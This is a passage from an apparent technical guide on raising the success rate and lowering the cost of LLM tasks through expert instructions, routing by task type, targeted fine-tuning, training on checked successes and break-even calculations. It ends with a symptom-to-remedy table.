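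Supplying instructions raised success by 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, where models probably already know more of the methods. In the three set-ups where models wrote their own instructions, success was 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no instructions. Some of these instructions contained confident mistakes, and writing them took effort away from the task.

The benchmark probably overstates the average benefit, because its builders rejected tasks on which the instructions made no measurable difference. Instructions also raise the cost of every later use, as *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) points out for longer prompts. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices given earlier, 2,000 extra tokens in each of 50 calls would cost $0.80 without caching, or about $0.06 with it. That is probably still cheaper than several more attempts at a long task.

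### Sending the weak category to another model

A user who needs a stronger model for one type of question doesn't have to pay for it on the others. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions of seven types in three languages, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 right for $7.69 per run. A table that assigned a model in advance to each kind of question got 262 right for $3.33.

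Lee used the same questions to build the table and to score it, so the reported gain in accuracy is probably too high. The gain is also hard to separate from noise, since 5.4% of individual results changed between two identical runs. The saving is more convincing, because the total bill changed by less than 4% between runs.

More elaborate routers, which predict the best model for each question, add less than one might expect. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models and 21 datasets and finds that several routers, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from that benchmark:

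| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| A correct model for each question whenever one exists, chosen in hindsight | 91.6 |

The best router achieves most of the gain from knowing which model suits each dataset. Doing much better requires predicting which model will answer a particular question correctly, and no router does that well yet. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that perfect prediction would cut the best model's errors by 54%, or its cost by 85% at the same quality. For now, a table that matches task categories to models is simpler than a router, and a user who has profiled several models already has the data for it.

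### Training on the weak skill

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow skill, changes the model itself, so every later attempt can benefit. It is practical mainly when the model is open-weight or a company's provider offers fine-tuning.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 to avoid small missteps in long tasks, such as repeating a command that had failed or stopping before the work was done. They rewarded only the model's action tokens and kept its reasoning close to the original model's. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 60.7% to 69.1%, and its general abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, did not decline.

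Developers usually add the trained changes to the model's weights and then round the result to a storage format, which can erase such a small repair. Here, rounding removed about two thirds of the change in the 16-bit model and would have removed 93% in a compressed version. A conventionally trained version lost most of its gain this way. Sandha and colleagues avoided the loss by rounding the weights at every training step. A buyer should therefore test a repaired model in the exact form that will be deployed.

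The training examples can come from compute-heavy search, in which the model makes many attempts and a check picks out the successes. Training on those successes makes success more likely next time. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model that writes small video games. In each of three rounds, the model made eight attempts at each of 111 training tasks, and the researchers kept the games that launched without an error.

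On 25 tasks from kinds of games the model had not trained on, training raised the share of attempts that launched cleanly from 8.8% to 42.2%, so the average number of attempts per success fell from about eleven to between two and three. Coverage with 32 attempts also rose, from 84% to 100%, so training did not narrow what the model could do here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' tests. Launching is only a minimal requirement for a game, but the number of games that also followed their brief, as judged by a model, rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts.

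The check matters even more here than in ordinary retries, because the model learns from whatever the check accepts. When Zhou and colleagues used a lenient check that passed 887 of 888 games, most of the training games were broken and the first round brought no gain. In their tests on programming problems, training on only correct programs added 7.4 points, while a set of the same size in which half were wrong added 3.6. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs did almost no harm, as long as enough remained to fill the set. For building a training set, a check that is too strict is therefore better than one that is too lenient.

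Retrying sometimes works better than training. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) compares the two on programs that had to be correct and run faster than a baseline. Sixteen attempts with an automatic check raised success from 53.3% to 99.9%, while brief training during the test reached only 30.6% because the model settled on mediocre early solutions. The set of tasks was small, and the training was much shorter than Zhou and colleagues'. Still, training may have nothing left to fix when retries with a good check already work.

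### When a one-off repair pays for itself

A repair costs money once, while retries cost money on every task. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives the break-even point:

number of tasks to break even = one-off cost / saving per task

*Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (2026) describes a system for which learning better ways to plan database queries cost $77.32. The system saves 4.6 cents per query, so it breaks even after about 1,700 queries. On a database twice as large, it saves 13.7 cents per query and breaks even after about 560.

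A targeted fix can be far cheaper. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), labeling 2,000 radiology reports and training a small model to extract information from them cost about $6. This breaks even with paying for GPT-4o, an older model, at roughly 900 reports a year over three years. The $6 excludes setup labor, which would usually cost much more than the computation.

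The saving from repairing a weak skill is the drop in cost per solved task. In the earlier example, raising the success rate from 2% to 20% cut that cost from $50 to $5, so a $10,000 repair with this effect would break even after about 220 solved tasks.

This assumes that retries stay as expensive as they are now. If new models make them cheaper, the repair saves less each month. Suppose the saving starts at S dollars a month and halves every h months. Added up over all future months, it comes to:

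total saving = S × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × S × h

A user who solves 100 such tasks a month saves $4,500 a month at first. If the saving halves every two months, the total will never exceed about $13,000. The $10,000 repair then takes more than four months to break even instead of just over two, and a $15,000 repair never breaks even. Expensive training is therefore easiest to justify when the task is frequent and the weakness persists in new models. A tool or a good set of instructions is a safer purchase because the user can often keep it when the model changes.

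### From symptom to first remedy

The table starts with problems that take few resources to rule out and ends with repairs that need a larger commitment. If several symptoms apply, the user should begin with the one listed first.

| Observed symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try | Sign to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model fails, or the official answer looks odd | The task or its answer key is faulty | Have a person check the task | The person finds no fault |
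| Results change when the user rewords the request | The instructions are unclear | State exactly what counts as success | Clearer wording doesn't raise repeat success |
| Attempts end at a token, time or step limit | The budget is too small for the task | Raise that limit | Attempts finish normally but are still wrong |
| A correct answer is often among the attempts, but the set-up submits a wrong one or none | Selection is weak or breaks down | Choose by tests, and keep an available answer if the judge fails | Nearly every task with a correct attempt ends in a correct submission |
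| Revision lowers the score | Accuracy is above r/(r + d) | Keep the first answer unless an outside test favors the revision | The model repairs almost no wrong answers |
| Attempts succeed some of the time, and a check recognizes success | The model makes occasional slips | Retry until the check accepts an answer | A solved task costs more than with a stronger model or a person |
| The same wrong answer comes back every time | The model misreads or lacks some information | Supply a tool, a closer view or the missing document | The model has the right information and still fails |
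| The model knows the subject but goes about the work in the wrong way | It doesn't know the specialists' procedure | Add instructions written by an expert | The model follows them and success doesn't rise |
| The model never succeeds within an affordable number of attempts, but another model does | The model lacks the skill | Send that category to the other model | The other model is too expensive or fails at the user's own tasks |
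| Failed attempts leave damage behind | The agent's actions can't be undone | Rehearse on a copy, or require approval before acting | The remaining damage costs more than the work is worth |
| Retries work, but the bill for them keeps coming | Success is possible but rare | Train on strictly checked successes | The repair won't pay for itself before a new model replaces it |
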